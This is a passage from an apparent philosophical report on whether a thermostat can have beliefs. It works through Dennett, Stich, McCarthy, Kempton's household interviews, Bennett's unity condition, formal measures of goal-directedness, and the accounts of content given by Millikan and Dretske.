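But spark plugs also come in many kinds that do the same job, and nobody thinks they have beliefs. Dennett made a stronger claim about people, that some patterns in their behavior can be described only from the intentional stance. We can describe the thermostat's pattern from the design stance by saying that it turns the heat on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. The contest would also go differently with a thermostat. A householder has to know the dial setting and the temperature to say that the thermostat believes the room is too cold. The engineer needs the same two facts to predict that the heat will come on, so neither would find the other's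 success mysterious.

### "Going along with the gag"

Dennett is much more guarded about the thermostat itself than his thesis would suggest. An intentional system is his term for anything the stance predicts well, and he calls the thermostat as degenerate a case of one as could hold our attention for more than a moment. "Going along with the gag", he is willing to grant it about half a dozen beliefs. For example, it can believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that turning on the boiler will warm the room. He then says that even this is too much, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank.

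McCarthy denied that the thermostat has any opinion about whether the heat is on. By Dennett's test, he was right about the reference thermostat. If the boiler fails to light, the thermostat does what it would have done anyway and keeps the circuit closed while the room gets colder. Ascribing to the thermostat a belief that the boiler is on, or that it is off, doesn't change any prediction.

Yet Dennett also insists that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really has an internal representation of the world. He imagines improving the thermostat step by step. He gives it an eye that can pick out people huddled and shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also lets it choose its own fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition ties its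 states more closely to heat and to this particular room, until eventually we say that it has beliefs about them. He concludes that the difference between the thermostat and us is one of degree, but so great that understanding the thermostat gives very little help in understanding us.

Someone could accept every step of this series and still deny that the thermostat has beliefs. There is no exact moment when a man who is losing his hair becomes bald, but a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. The series shows that any boundary between believers and other things will be rough, but not which side the thermostat falls on. Dennett's wording supports both answers. On his account, success with the stance makes something a believer in the fullest sense, but he writes of the thermostat's "belief-like states" and reserves beliefs about heat for the improved model. He is probably closest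 to the cautious judge, who thinks that the ascription is literally true and that very little follows from it.

### Stich's complaint and Dennett's answer

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought this wavering ran through all of Dennett's work on belief. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published in the early 1980s, Stich (2011) wrote that Dennett's instrumentalism was hard to attack because "the target refuses to stay still". An instrumentalist treats beliefs as devices for calculating what people will do, which need not correspond to anything inside those people, while a realist thinks people really have beliefs. Stich quoted one article in which Dennett says that everyday psychology is instrumentalistic and, a few pages later, places ordinary beliefs somewhere between calculating devices and real inner states.

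Stich also thought Dennett had made a concession that was fatal to his own view. Dennett had admitted that we would have to reconsider who is a believer if we discovered that some "people" were puppets that Martians controlled remotely. Stich pointed out that the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If predictability is all there is to being a believer, the discovery shouldn't matter.

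Suppose the thermostat on the wall is an empty box, and a neighbour with a thermometer and a remote switch turns the furnace on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Every prediction we used to make about the box still comes true, but most people would now say the neighbour is the one who thinks the room is cold. Dennett could reply that the believer is now the box and the neighbour together, but he would then need some reason besides successful prediction for drawing the boundary there.

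Stich's other main objection concerns rationality. Dennett starts from the ideal of a perfectly rational agent and revises downwards. But when a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich the wrong change, Stich assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, rather than looking for a strange belief about what quarters are worth. Stich thinks we measure other people against ourselves and not against an ideal, which is why ordinary mistakes don't puzzle us. Dennett's ideal also looks odd when applied to the thermostat, which comes closer to it than the boy does because it never gets a sum wrong. Stich's account would make the thermostat a very poor candidate for belief, because he thinks we have trouble saying what a creature believes when its inferences are very different from ours, and the thermostat makes none.

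Dennett gave his fullest answer to the charge of wavering a decade later, in *Real Patterns* (1991), where he compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Calculations that use a centre of gravity come out right, so it would be strange to call it an illusion, even though nobody finds one by taking an object apart. He proposed that a pattern in some data is real if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list. He illustrated this with pictures of black and white bars, each made of 900 dots, with different amounts of random noise. A fairly clean picture can be described as "ten black, ten white, and so on" plus a list of exceptions, which takes much less than 900 bits. For the noisiest picture, listing the exceptions takes up all the bits that the description saves. Dennett called his position "mild realism", but he left the choice between "realism" and "instrumentalism" to anyone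 who still found the labels illuminating.

The definition is exact enough to try on the thermostat. If we record the switch once a minute from 6:00 to 9:20 on the sample morning, we get 200 entries of one bit each. But we could just say that the switch started on and changed at minutes 60 and 180. Once we have agreed on the format, that takes one bit for the starting position and eight for each of the two times, or 17 bits in all. So the thermostat's behaviour contains a real pattern. But the lectern's behaviour has an even shorter description, because it never changes. A short description shows that there is some order, which may have nothing to do with belief.

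Thirty years later, Millhouse (2021) still found it unclear how far Dennett's account was committed to realism. He proposed the stricter criterion that a short program should be able to interpret the physical system as having the pattern. The thermostat would probably also pass this test, since a program that reads the switch and prints "too cold" or "too hot" needs only a couple of lines. But the lectern would probably pass as well, because its program needs only one line.

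### McCarthy's notes on the lecture

McCarthy wrote down his doubts about Dennett's test within weeks of the lecture. In his notes, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979, file dated 17 December), he suggested that Dennett's defence of belief talk might be "overly pragmatist", and wanted more about how machines and brains physically represent beliefs. He also suspected that the intentional stance was an example of the design stance, because a system with limited information and computing power would have to work that way to achieve its goals.

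McCarthy's main complaint was that Dennett required a needlessly complete set of beliefs and desires. He was not convinced that we must always ascribe goals to a thing to ascribe beliefs to it, and he guessed that much less complete sets would be reasonable. McCarthy thought Dennett had set the standard high to persuade behaviourists, who distrust all talk of inner states. He compared Dennett's standard to starting the number system at 2, a comparison he used again in 1983, and placed the thermostat at level 1, or maybe 2.

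Allowing partial structures would help with McCarthy's thermostat with the cut wires, because it could still believe that the room is cold without having a working goal. But an ordinary wall thermometer, which never had a goal, would then seem to have beliefs too, and McCarthy's notes give no rule for excluding it.

McCarthy also disagreed with Dennett's claim that we must go back to the physical stance when a thing breaks down. He pointed out that if you notice your alarm clock is running slow, you can still predict when it will ring without knowing what is inside it. In the same way, we can often predict people's errors from their false beliefs, and the textbook author with the badly placed ovens can use his thermostat's false beliefs to predict that his study will be cold.

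McCarthy ended the notes by claiming that ordinary users often know things about a thermostat that they can best express in terms of beliefs and goals, even though repairmen combine the design and physical stances. He offered no evidence for this, but an anthropologist later interviewed some ordinary users.

### How householders think thermostats work

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) concluded that Americans use two theories. He drew on interviews with 30 Michigan households about managing energy and eight focused interviews with 12 people about keeping warm and using the thermostat. He also used two years of hourly thermostat settings from 26 New Jersey townhouses, whose residents he couldn't interview.

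According to the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the temperature and turns the furnace on and off to keep it steady. A Michigan farmer said that once the house gets up to the temperature he wants, "she'll kick off automatically". Kempton inferred from this and other remarks, such as those about the thermostat "feeling it is too cold", that the speakers picture a little person who feels the temperature and works a switch.

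People who hold the valve theory think the dial works something like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared it to stepping on the gas pedal. In a cold house he might turn the dial up high to get warm quickly and then turn it down, though he felt this was rather sinful. When asked what keeps a house at a steady temperature, he said the heat coming in has to equal the heat disappearing. In his view, the person at the dial has to find that balance.

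Of the 12 people, two gave the valve theory in full and at least three more gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 homes that Kempton cites, 62% of those asked said that a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would turn the thermostat past the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them first. Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans use at least part of the valve theory, but the samples are small and he had no national survey to check the figure against. His impression was that most people combine the two theories.

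These results give McCarthy some support. The people who talked about the thermostat as though it had feelings also held the theory that heating engineers consider simplified but essentially correct. But Kempton didn't test whether talking that way helped them predict anything. The results are harder to reconcile with Dennett's claim that the intentional strategy works on a thermostat because its designers made it easy to understand and operate that way. If Kempton's estimate is roughly right, the designers didn't achieve this for many of their customers.

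The valve theory is also useful at home, even though it is wrong about the mechanism. It leads people to turn up the heat in colder weather, which is often right because outlying rooms lose heat, and to expect correctly that higher settings use more fuel. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had falsely concluded that turning the heat down for a while saves no fuel. A householder who checks only these predictions could find that the valve theory does better, although it is the worse account of the thermostat. Dennett can reply that he means success over all possible predictions, including those that nobody at home checks.

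### Turning the dial from 20 to 30 °C

The two theories differ on one such prediction. The example here is not Kempton's, and its numbers are invented. A room is at 15 °C, and the furnace is already running, warming it by 2 °C an hour, ignoring heat loss. Someone who is cold turns the dial of the reference thermostat from 20 to 30. The valve theorist expects this to produce 50% more heat. The person using belief talk knows only that the thermostat wants the room at 30 °C, believes it is too cold, and can call for heat.

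| Question | Valve theorist | Feedback theorist | Belief talk alone | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the furnace give more heat at once? | Yes | No | Doesn't settle it | No |
| When does the room reach 20 °C? | After 1 hour 40 minutes | After 2½ hours, as before | Doesn't settle it | After 2½ hours |
| What happens at 21 °C? | The heat keeps coming | The furnace stays on | It still believes the room is too cold, so the heat stays on | The furnace stays on |
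| When does the furnace stop? | When someone turns it off | At about 30 °C | When it no longer believes the room is too cold, at about 30 °C | At 31 °C, after 8 hours |

Belief talk gets the last two rows roughly right, while the valve theorist gets the last one wrong. But belief talk could even mislead on the first two rows. A person who wanted the room ten degrees warmer than before might well try harder, perhaps by lighting a second heater. Anyone who imagined the thermostat as that sort of person would expect it to try harder too, which is the valve theorist's mistake. Imagining Kempton's little person avoids this mistake only because all he can do is work a switch.

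Once we know about the switch, describing the thermostat as having beliefs gives us all the answers the feedback theorist has. But the feedback theorist reached them without mentioning beliefs, and the philosopher Jonathan Bennett concluded in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that in such a case the belief account is false.

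## Asking whether a simpler description does as well: Bennett's condition

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) agreed that a thermostat behaves in some ways like a thinking animal and that the likeness is worth pointing out. He thought that talk of beliefs requires at least a true statement of the form "it does whatever it thinks will bring about G". A thermostat fits this form, since G can be a room at the right temperature. Bennett ranked it above the vending machine, another philosophers' example, which has no plausible G. Getting coins can't be the machine's goal, for instance, because it does nothing to get them. But Bennett still thought it a mistake to say that a thermostat has beliefs, because a description that doesn't mention them does just as well.

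### Four ways to justify belief talk

Chemistry applies to far more things than psychology does, goes deeper and can be more exact. Bennett therefore asked why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its beliefs and desires rather than by its chemistry, and he considered four answers.

Descartes thought that some movements have no physical explanation, so only thoughts can explain them. Bennett said that nobody believes this today. A more modest reason for explaining behavior by beliefs is that we often don't know the chemistry. That is true, but anyone who relied on it would have to give up belief talk as physiology improved, and it doesn't justify attributing beliefs to a thermostat, which engineers understand completely. Another answer is that belief talk needs no justification, because we may look at things however we like. Bennett thought that much of Dennett's writing sounded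 like this, and that this attitude led to thermostats being credited with beliefs.

He accepted the answer that belief talk picks out patterns that a physical description would miss. A hungry animal may run, dig, swim or keep still, depending on what it has seen, heard or smelled. "It does what it thinks will get it food" covers all these cases. A physiologist who described each one in full would probably find nothing common to them that the animal's other movements lack.

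Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, imagined a predator approaching an animal whose brain a physiologist knows almost perfectly. The physiologist predicts that the animal will go towards a certain tree and make climbing movements, but his prediction is only approximate, so he can't say whether it will reach the tree or hold on tightly enough to survive. Someone who knows only what the animal believes and wants may have no idea whether it will climb, swim or lie still, but can predict that it will do something to improve its chances, which the physiologist can't predict.

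The reference thermostat, by contrast, can warm the room only by closing its switch, so the predictions "it will close its switch" and "it will do what it can to warm the room" are either both true or both false.

### The unity condition

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett made this into a formal requirement, the unity condition. A system x genuinely has beliefs and desires only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs for which both of these are true:

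- One account in terms of belief and desire covers the whole class. There is a single kind of goal, G, and on each occasion x acted because it thought that what it was doing was the way to get G.
- No single mechanical generalisation covers the class.

A mechanical generalisation has the form "whenever x receives an input of one sensory kind, x makes a movement of one motor kind". A particular smell is a sensory kind, but "evidence of food" is not, because a smell, a rustle and a footprint can all be evidence of food and have nothing else in common. Closing the jaws is a motor kind, but "doing something that tends to get food" is not, because it groups movements by their results. Bennett allowed a single generalisation to include a few variables, such as the direction in which an animal strikes. He offered the condition as necessary for belief, but not sufficient.

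One of Bennett's examples is an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of chemical C in the water. It fails the condition because this description already covers everything it does on these occasions, with no need to say that it wants food and thinks some is near. His other animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many clues. It meets the condition because the situations in which it acts are best described together as ones where it can do something that will bring it food, and its movements as ones that bring it food.

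As it stands, though, that description fits only an animal that never makes a mistake. Suppose a fox digs at a burrow that smells of rabbit, but the rabbit left an hour ago. The fox is surely after food, but digging there won't bring any, so the description doesn't fit.

Bennett's remedy was the "comparison set". For any search for food, this is the set of situations that resemble the actual one in relevant ways, given the animal's senses, and in which the animal really can do something to get food. For the fox, it would include burrows that smell the same and contain a rabbit. The corrected generalisation is that the animal always moves in a way that would probably bring it food if its situation belonged to the comparison set. Usually it does belong, and when it doesn't, the animal has made an error. This description still mentions food, and Bennett said the animal's beliefs are about getting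 food because he thought no simpler description could cover all its searches.

### The thermostat's single rule

Bennett's thermostat is set to 68 °F, closes its switch at 66 and opens it at 70. The reference thermostat works the same way. All its inputs are temperatures of one strip and all its outputs are positions of one switch, and the rule from the start of this report connects them without mentioning 20 °C as a goal. Turning the dial only changes the two numbers in the rule, which Bennett's definition allows. The rule also covers the dead band, where the switch's last position matters.

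We can even construct a comparison set for the thermostat, consisting of cases where a strip this warm means that the house is warm. When the textbook author's ovens warm the wall, his thermostat turns off the heat in a cold house, which would have been the right thing to do in those cases. So the thermostat can make something like an error, but this doesn't help it meet Bennett's condition. We need the idea of food to see what all the fox's searches have in common, successful or not, whereas "the strip is at 21 °C" already describes what warm afternoons and baking evenings have in common.

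The animal with the tentacles is alive and fails for the same reason, so the result does not depend on the thermostat being a machine. Bennett also discussed a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue, and seems to want the fly and to think that this is how to get it. But he expected that if we found one simple mechanism linking the fly's position to the tongue's movement, thoughtful people would say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" He took this reaction as evidence that his condition matches the ordinary idea of belief.

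He also required that a creature's many mechanisms should not serve the same goal by coincidence. He imagined a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. The cities all happen to elect their councils by ward, but that gives us no reason to expect Joe to hate the next such city he visits. But if an animal's ancestors survived because they were good at getting food, or if the animal can learn, we can expect it to go after food in ways we haven't yet seen. We could expect the same of a creature whose designer built in its mechanisms for that purpose. The thermostat meets this requirement as well as any machine could, because someone designed it to keep rooms warm. But it has only one mechanism, so there are no others to predict.

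Bennett treated the condition as a matter of degree. Belief talk is fully justified when the pattern involves thousands of mechanisms, and "so-so" in many cases between one mechanism and thousands. Dennett's series of improved thermostats showed only that there is no sharp line, and Bennett's condition helps locate roughly where belief talk starts to be justified. Once the thermostat can see people shivering and hear someone say that it is cold, its inputs have nothing in common except that they are all evidence of cold. Bennett allowed that one kind of movement is enough if the clues vary in this way, so he could put the start at about this point.

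### All thermostats at once

McCarthy noted that belief talk also groups together thermostats whose mechanisms differ. Strictly, this is irrelevant to the unity condition, which concerns the inputs and outputs of one system. It also doesn't justify belief talk for furnace thermostats as a class, because the rule about 19 and 21 °C groups them just as well.

The case is better for a wider class that includes radiator valves, refrigerator controls and devices that open a greenhouse window. Their movements have nothing in common except that they bring a temperature back towards a target. But a spring trap, a glue board and a box with a trapdoor share little except that they catch mice, and like Dennett's spark plugs, they have no beliefs. The devices in each group have in common what people buy them for. We expect an unfamiliar thermostat to keep a room warm somehow because we know what its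 manufacturer wanted it to do. That prediction relies on the manufacturer's beliefs and desires rather than the thermostat's.

### False or only unnecessary?

Bennett called the belief account of the thermostat false, which goes further than his comments on Dennett, where he wrote more often about when belief talk is justified. McCarthy could have agreed that Bennett's rule makes the thermostat's beliefs unnecessary, but not that it is false to ascribe them.

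Two descriptions can also cover exactly the same cases and both be true, as "triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" do. To get from "unnecessary" to "false", Bennett needed a further premise, taken from his earlier work, that the concepts of belief and desire are nothing if they don't explain anything. If that is right, and the rule leaves nothing for the thermostat's belief to explain, then the thermostat has no belief. But someone who thinks that a belief is an inner state with a certain job can reject the premise, and say that the bend of the strip does that job and that the rule describes how. The unity condition gives good reason to think that belief talk about a thermostat is unnecessary, but the conclusion that it is false depends on Bennett's premise.

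Two other objections seem less serious. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that on Bennett's view a creature could stop counting as having beliefs when somebody discovered its mechanism. Bennett answered that what matters is whether there is a single mechanism, not whether anyone knows about it. The thermostat's status is therefore the same for the engineer and the householder, as Dennett also wanted. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies would not catch them intentionally. Bennett accepted this if the creature also responded to only one kind of stimulus, and said he would think worse of his theory if it attributed thoughts to such a creature.

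Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that one theorist's unifying concept is another's "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms". A tropism is a fixed response, such as a plant's bending towards light. Where Bennett sees an animal seeking food, a sceptic could write a long list of separate responses, such as digging when it smells one thing and climbing when it hears another. Dennett thought that some creatures respond to reasons better than others, but that none, including humans, does so perfectly, just as no bearing is frictionless.

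This reply works well for people, because their list would be so long that even a shorthand would be worth having. The thermostat's list has two entries. Dennett did not try to defend the thermostat example, and said only that he had used the vending machine because it was an even worse one. Bennett had already granted that justification comes in degrees, but thought that some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". On the thermostat, then, the two philosophers disagree only about whether it is just above the bottom of the scale or below it.

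### Weighing a goal against a rule

Neither philosopher said how long the list must be before the shorthand is worth having. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned a similar question into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its output for each input, and an agent by a goal that it pursues more or less well. They start by treating the two kinds of description as equally likely, and then use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If all the agent descriptions together give the observed behaviour probability M_g, and all the device descriptions give it M_d, then:

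P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In the most general version, each device description starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, and goals can get weights the same way. Each extra bit halves a description's starting weight, so a long list of special cases gets very little.

They tried a simpler version on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device descriptions made its path more than 200 million times as probable as the agent descriptions did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent descriptions made its path about 900 times as probable as the device descriptions did. The agent descriptions still did better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed. A triangle that followed the walls counted as a device. An observer might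 say that it wanted to avoid the walls, but the calculation included only the four balloons as goals, so no agent description could use that one.

Orseau and colleagues placed the thermostat "on the knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple to state, though they didn't calculate a probability for it. By contrast, the network that chose moves for the Go program AlphaGo consists mostly of a huge list of numbers, so "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description.

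A simplified version of their method, with one rule and one goal at a time, shows what the knife edge is. The comfort goal in this table is to keep the room between 19 and 21 °C. At 20 °C either switch position will do for the moment, so an agent with only this goal is equally likely to choose either. The comfort-and-wear goal also requires the switch to move as seldom as possible. Each entry is the probability that the switch would behave as it did on the sample morning.

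| Time | Temperature | Switch | Rule | Comfort goal | Comfort-and-wear goal | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 18 °C | on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 6:40 | 20 °C | on | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 7:00 | 21 °C | off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 8:00 | 20 °C | off | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 9:00 | 19 °C | on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 9:20 | 20 °C | on | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| All six | | | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1/64 |

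If the rule and the comfort goal start with equal weights, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is (1/8) / (1/8 + 1), or 1/9. With the comfort-and-wear goal instead, the probability is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 if that goal takes one more bit to state than the rule, and rises to 2/3 if the goal takes one bit less. The rule and the comfort-and-wear goal make the same prediction every time, so more observation won't change the probability for that goal.

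### A perfect score against a coin toss

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a measure that compares a goal with chance instead of with a rule. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, they consider every level of success that an agent could have, and for each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then find which of these models best predicts what the system really does, and subtract the score of someone who guesses at random:

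MEG = max E[ Σ (log π(D) − log 1/n) ]

Here π(D) is the probability a model assigns to a decision D, n is the number of options, the sum is over all decisions, the maximum is over the models, and E is the average over what the system does.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 80% and has an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or log 2, the maximum for a choice between two options.

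By this measure, the thermostat does as well as the perfect mouse whenever the room is at one of its limits, because it always makes the one choice that serves the goal. If we treat the six rows of the table as separate decisions, it scores log 8 (2.08) for the comfort goal and log 64 (4.16) for the comfort-and-wear goal. The second score is the highest possible for six choices between two options.

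The thermostat scores so well because MEG compares predictions based on a goal only with a coin toss. The thermostat's own rule would predict the switch at least as well as either goal, but MEG leaves that rule out. MEG is therefore closer to Dennett's test than to Bennett's, and a high score doesn't show that a system meets the unity condition.

The 4.16 also needs some discounting because, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, any system without randomness can get the top score if the goal is allowed to be about its own actions. A thermostat whose switch has jammed on would get the top score for the goal of keeping the switch on. The comfort-and-wear goal is partly about the switch, so the lower score is probably fairer. A high score also doesn't mean that the system serves the goal well. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a hot room and lets a cold one get colder, would score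 as well at the two limits as a normal one, because the measure counts consistent failure as highly as consistent success. The researchers note that a minus sign would fix this.

### Too many goals that fit

The jammed switch is an example of a more general problem. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) showed that any system's behaviour is the best possible for some combination of goal and beliefs. If the system has no randomness, some combination makes its behaviour better than any alternative. For instance, we can say it believes it will have no chance of success unless it does exactly what it does. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

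The reference thermostat has no randomness, so the stronger result applies to it, as it does to the jammed one. McGregor and colleagues describe this as a challenge to the approach of *Agents and Devices*, because no behaviour could rule out every agent description. Weighting by length seems to meet the challenge in this case. Stating the artificial goal means writing out the thermostat's whole rule and then adding that the thermostat believes anything else would be fatal, so the rule alone is always shorter. McGregor and colleagues can't yet say which ascriptions are better, and they call this a crucial missing part of their theory. They still think thermostats are worth studying, because a theory should explain in what sense even a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, whether or not it is one.

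Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, concluded that no objective measure of goal-directedness is possible. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They argue, among other things, that we can always state a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or any food. Likewise, "keep the room between 19 and 21 °C" and "keep the room between 19 and 21 °C until March" fit the sample morning equally well.

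The thermostat's scores support them up to a point, since its probability of being an agent rose from 1/9 to 1/2 when we added a clause about wear. But two people who agree on the goals, the rules and their weights will get the same answer. Dennett said much the same about how well the intentional stance works.

A change in the thermostat's surroundings could show whether the rule or the comfort-and-wear goal describes it better. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that such changes may distinguish a system's true goals from those that only fit its behaviour so far. Suppose an electrician reverses the connection, so that closing the switch turns the furnace off. At 19 °C the thermostat will close its switch as usual and leave it closed while the room gets colder, as the rule predicts. Anyone who thought the thermostat wanted a comfortable room would expect it to try the other position eventually.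 To keep the goal, they would have to say that the thermostat believes closing the switch warms the room, and that it will go on believing this however cold the room gets.

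## Working out what the states are about and when they are false

Anyone who says the rewired thermostat has a false belief assumes that its states are about the room. McCarthy made the same assumption in his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, where he thought it proper to tell a child that a candle under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". If the thermostat's state were about its own metal strip, the candle wouldn't fool it, because the strip is hot.

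### What the candle does

Suppose the dial is at 20 °C, the room is at 18 and the furnace is running. The child holds up the candle, the strip warms to 26, and the switch opens on the way. The furnace stops in a cold room. On a hot afternoon, with the whole room at 26, the strip would have bent just as far and opened the switch at the same point. The content of the resulting state could be any of these:

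| Possible content | Hot afternoon: room 26 °C, strip 26 °C | Candle: room 18 °C, strip 26 °C |
|---|---|---|
| "The room is too hot" | True | False |
| "The air beside the thermostat is too hot" | True | True |
| "The strip is too hot" | True | True |
| "Open the switch" | An order, which the switch carries out | An order, which the switch carries out |

The thermostat can be wrong only if its state has the first content. An order can't be false, so a state that amounts only to an order isn't a belief. If the state is about the strip, the thermostat will be right as long as its parts work, which makes "belief" an odd word for that state.

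We can't tell which content is correct by watching the thermostat. The switch opens when the strip reaches 21 °C, whatever has warmed it. Usually the room warms the air by the wall, the air warms the strip and the strip opens the switch, so the first three descriptions become true at about the same time.

Ruth Millikan (1991) explains why this problem is hard in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*. She points out that we can't define representation just by describing how a thinker is related to the world when the representation is true, because false representations and things that aren't representations at all would both fail to fit that description. If the child holds the candle under a brass doorknob, the knob also gets hot in a cold room, but nobody would call the knob mistaken. On ordinary days the knob's temperature follows the room's about as well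 as the strip's does, so something else must distinguish the strip from the knob.

### "The A is too F"

Dennett doubted that a simple thermostat's states are about temperature. He first granted it some beliefs about the room and the boiler, then replaced the words in them with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F, it should do K. He did this because the same control mechanism, attached to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

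We can try this on the reference thermostat by replacing the strip with a float in a water tank, so that the float moves the contact, and wiring the switch to a pump. The magnet still holds the contact shut for a while, so with the right linkage the pump starts when the water falls to 19 centimetres and stops at 21. On a train, a speed gauge could move the contact and the switch could work the throttle.

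| | House | Tank | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the room | the tank | the train |
| Too F | too hot | too full | too fast |
| Too G | too cold | too empty | too slow |
| K | run the furnace | run the pump | open the throttle |

The switch and magnet do the same thing in all three places, so they can't be what makes the states about a room. Similarly, someone can connect a computer to any sensors and motors without changing its computation, so the computation alone doesn't determine what its symbols stand for.

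The argument depends on what we count as part of the thermostat. Dennett treats the temperature sensor as an attachment, but in a bimetal thermostat the strip is most of the device, and it can't measure the speed of a train. If we include the strip, the states are at least about temperature. They still aren't about a room, because the same thermostat would work in a greenhouse or an incubator. Their content is then something like "it is too hot here", which is true when there is a candle under the strip.

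Dennett uses the thermostat's surroundings to determine what its beliefs are about. He says that its belief about whether the boiler is on concerns the particular boiler at the other end of its wire, and asks what other boiler anyone would say it was about. This answer is good for the boiler but weaker for the room, because the thermostat touches only a few cubic centimetres of air. Its location gives us no reason to say that its state is about the room at 18 °C rather than about that air.

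### Adding senses

Dennett imagined improving the thermostat step by step so that its states would be about something definite. Each addition makes the device harder to use for anything except heating. If someone wired it to control a train's speed, its eye would still detect shivering people and it would still order fuel in response, neither of which would help.

Dennett also puts the point more formally, treating the device's internal states as a system of statements with blanks in them. A model is any way of filling in the blanks that makes everything fit. The plain thermostat has a great many models, including the three in the table. Every new connection to the world rules some out, until in practice only one is left, although Dennett says that in principle there is always more than one. The added connections also make the device sensitive to being in the wrong place. If it were moved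 to a new setting, it would register the change and adjust, whereas a plain thermostat would go on switching as before.

Suppose a candle under the improved thermostat heats the strip to 26 °C while the eye detects people huddling together. If one state is about the strip and the other is about a pattern of light in the eye, both are accurate. The states conflict only if both are about how warm the room is. A device that ignored its strip whenever everyone was shivering would be treating the strip's reading as wrong. The reference thermostat has only the strip, so it has no other reading that could conflict with the strip's.

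What people's beliefs are about also depends on facts outside them. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except in some way that nobody there could detect, such as the chemistry of what people call water. If you suddenly changed places with your replica on Twin Earth, you would never know. Dennett compares you to the simple control system that can't tell whether it is regulating temperature, speed or a volume of water. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your own cellar partly because of where you live. So it is no special defect in a thermostat that its insides don't determine what its states are about. Dennett thinks people differ from thermostats in how good the substitute has to be, since a tank will do for a thermostat but your Twin Earth must match Earth in almost every detail.

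Memory also makes a difference, though Dennett doesn't discuss it. If your friends carried you to another house while you slept, and you woke up thinking the boiler was on, you would be thinking of your own boiler. If they moved the thermostat, its states would be about the new boiler as soon as somebody connected the wires, because it keeps nothing from the old house except the position of its switch.

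### Dretske on information

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build an account of belief out of something that instruments already have. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, says that a signal r carries the information that s is F when:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given its reading, there must be some. Dretske accepts that a spring might break or a prankster might interfere, but he ignores such possibilities when deciding what information an instrument carries, because otherwise no instrument would carry any.

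Information of this kind is rather selective. *Dretske's Compass*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, gives Dretske's example of a compass, which indicates magnetic north but not the habitat of polar bears, even though polar bears live there. In the same way, the strip can carry the information that the room is at 18 °C without carrying the information that it is the coldest room in the street, even if both are true. Dretske saw "traces of mentality" in this, and thought that thermometers and voltmeters differ from us in degree.

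But information can't be false. If the room is at 18 °C, nothing carries the information that it is hot. The child with the candle is one of Dretske's pranksters, and the definition implies only that the strip has stopped carrying information about the room.

The definition also gives an awkward result for the switch. If the switch is on, the room hasn't reached 21 °C since it was last at 19 °C, so the switch carries the information that the room is below 21 °C. If the switch is off, it carries the information that the room is above 19 °C. Both statements are true at 20 °C, and neither means "too cold" or "too hot".

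Dretske nevertheless gives a reason to look for any belief in the switch and not in the strip. He thought forming a belief involves discarding information. When you look at a red apple in a bowl, you take in its colour, its size and what is next to it, but your belief that it is an apple leaves all that out. The strip bends differently at 15 and at 18 °C, while the switch is on at both, so the switch discards the difference. The switch resembles a believer only in this respect, because it responds to a single quantity, temperature, whereas a child who has learned what a bird is can recognise birds of many shapes and colours.

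### What the strip is for

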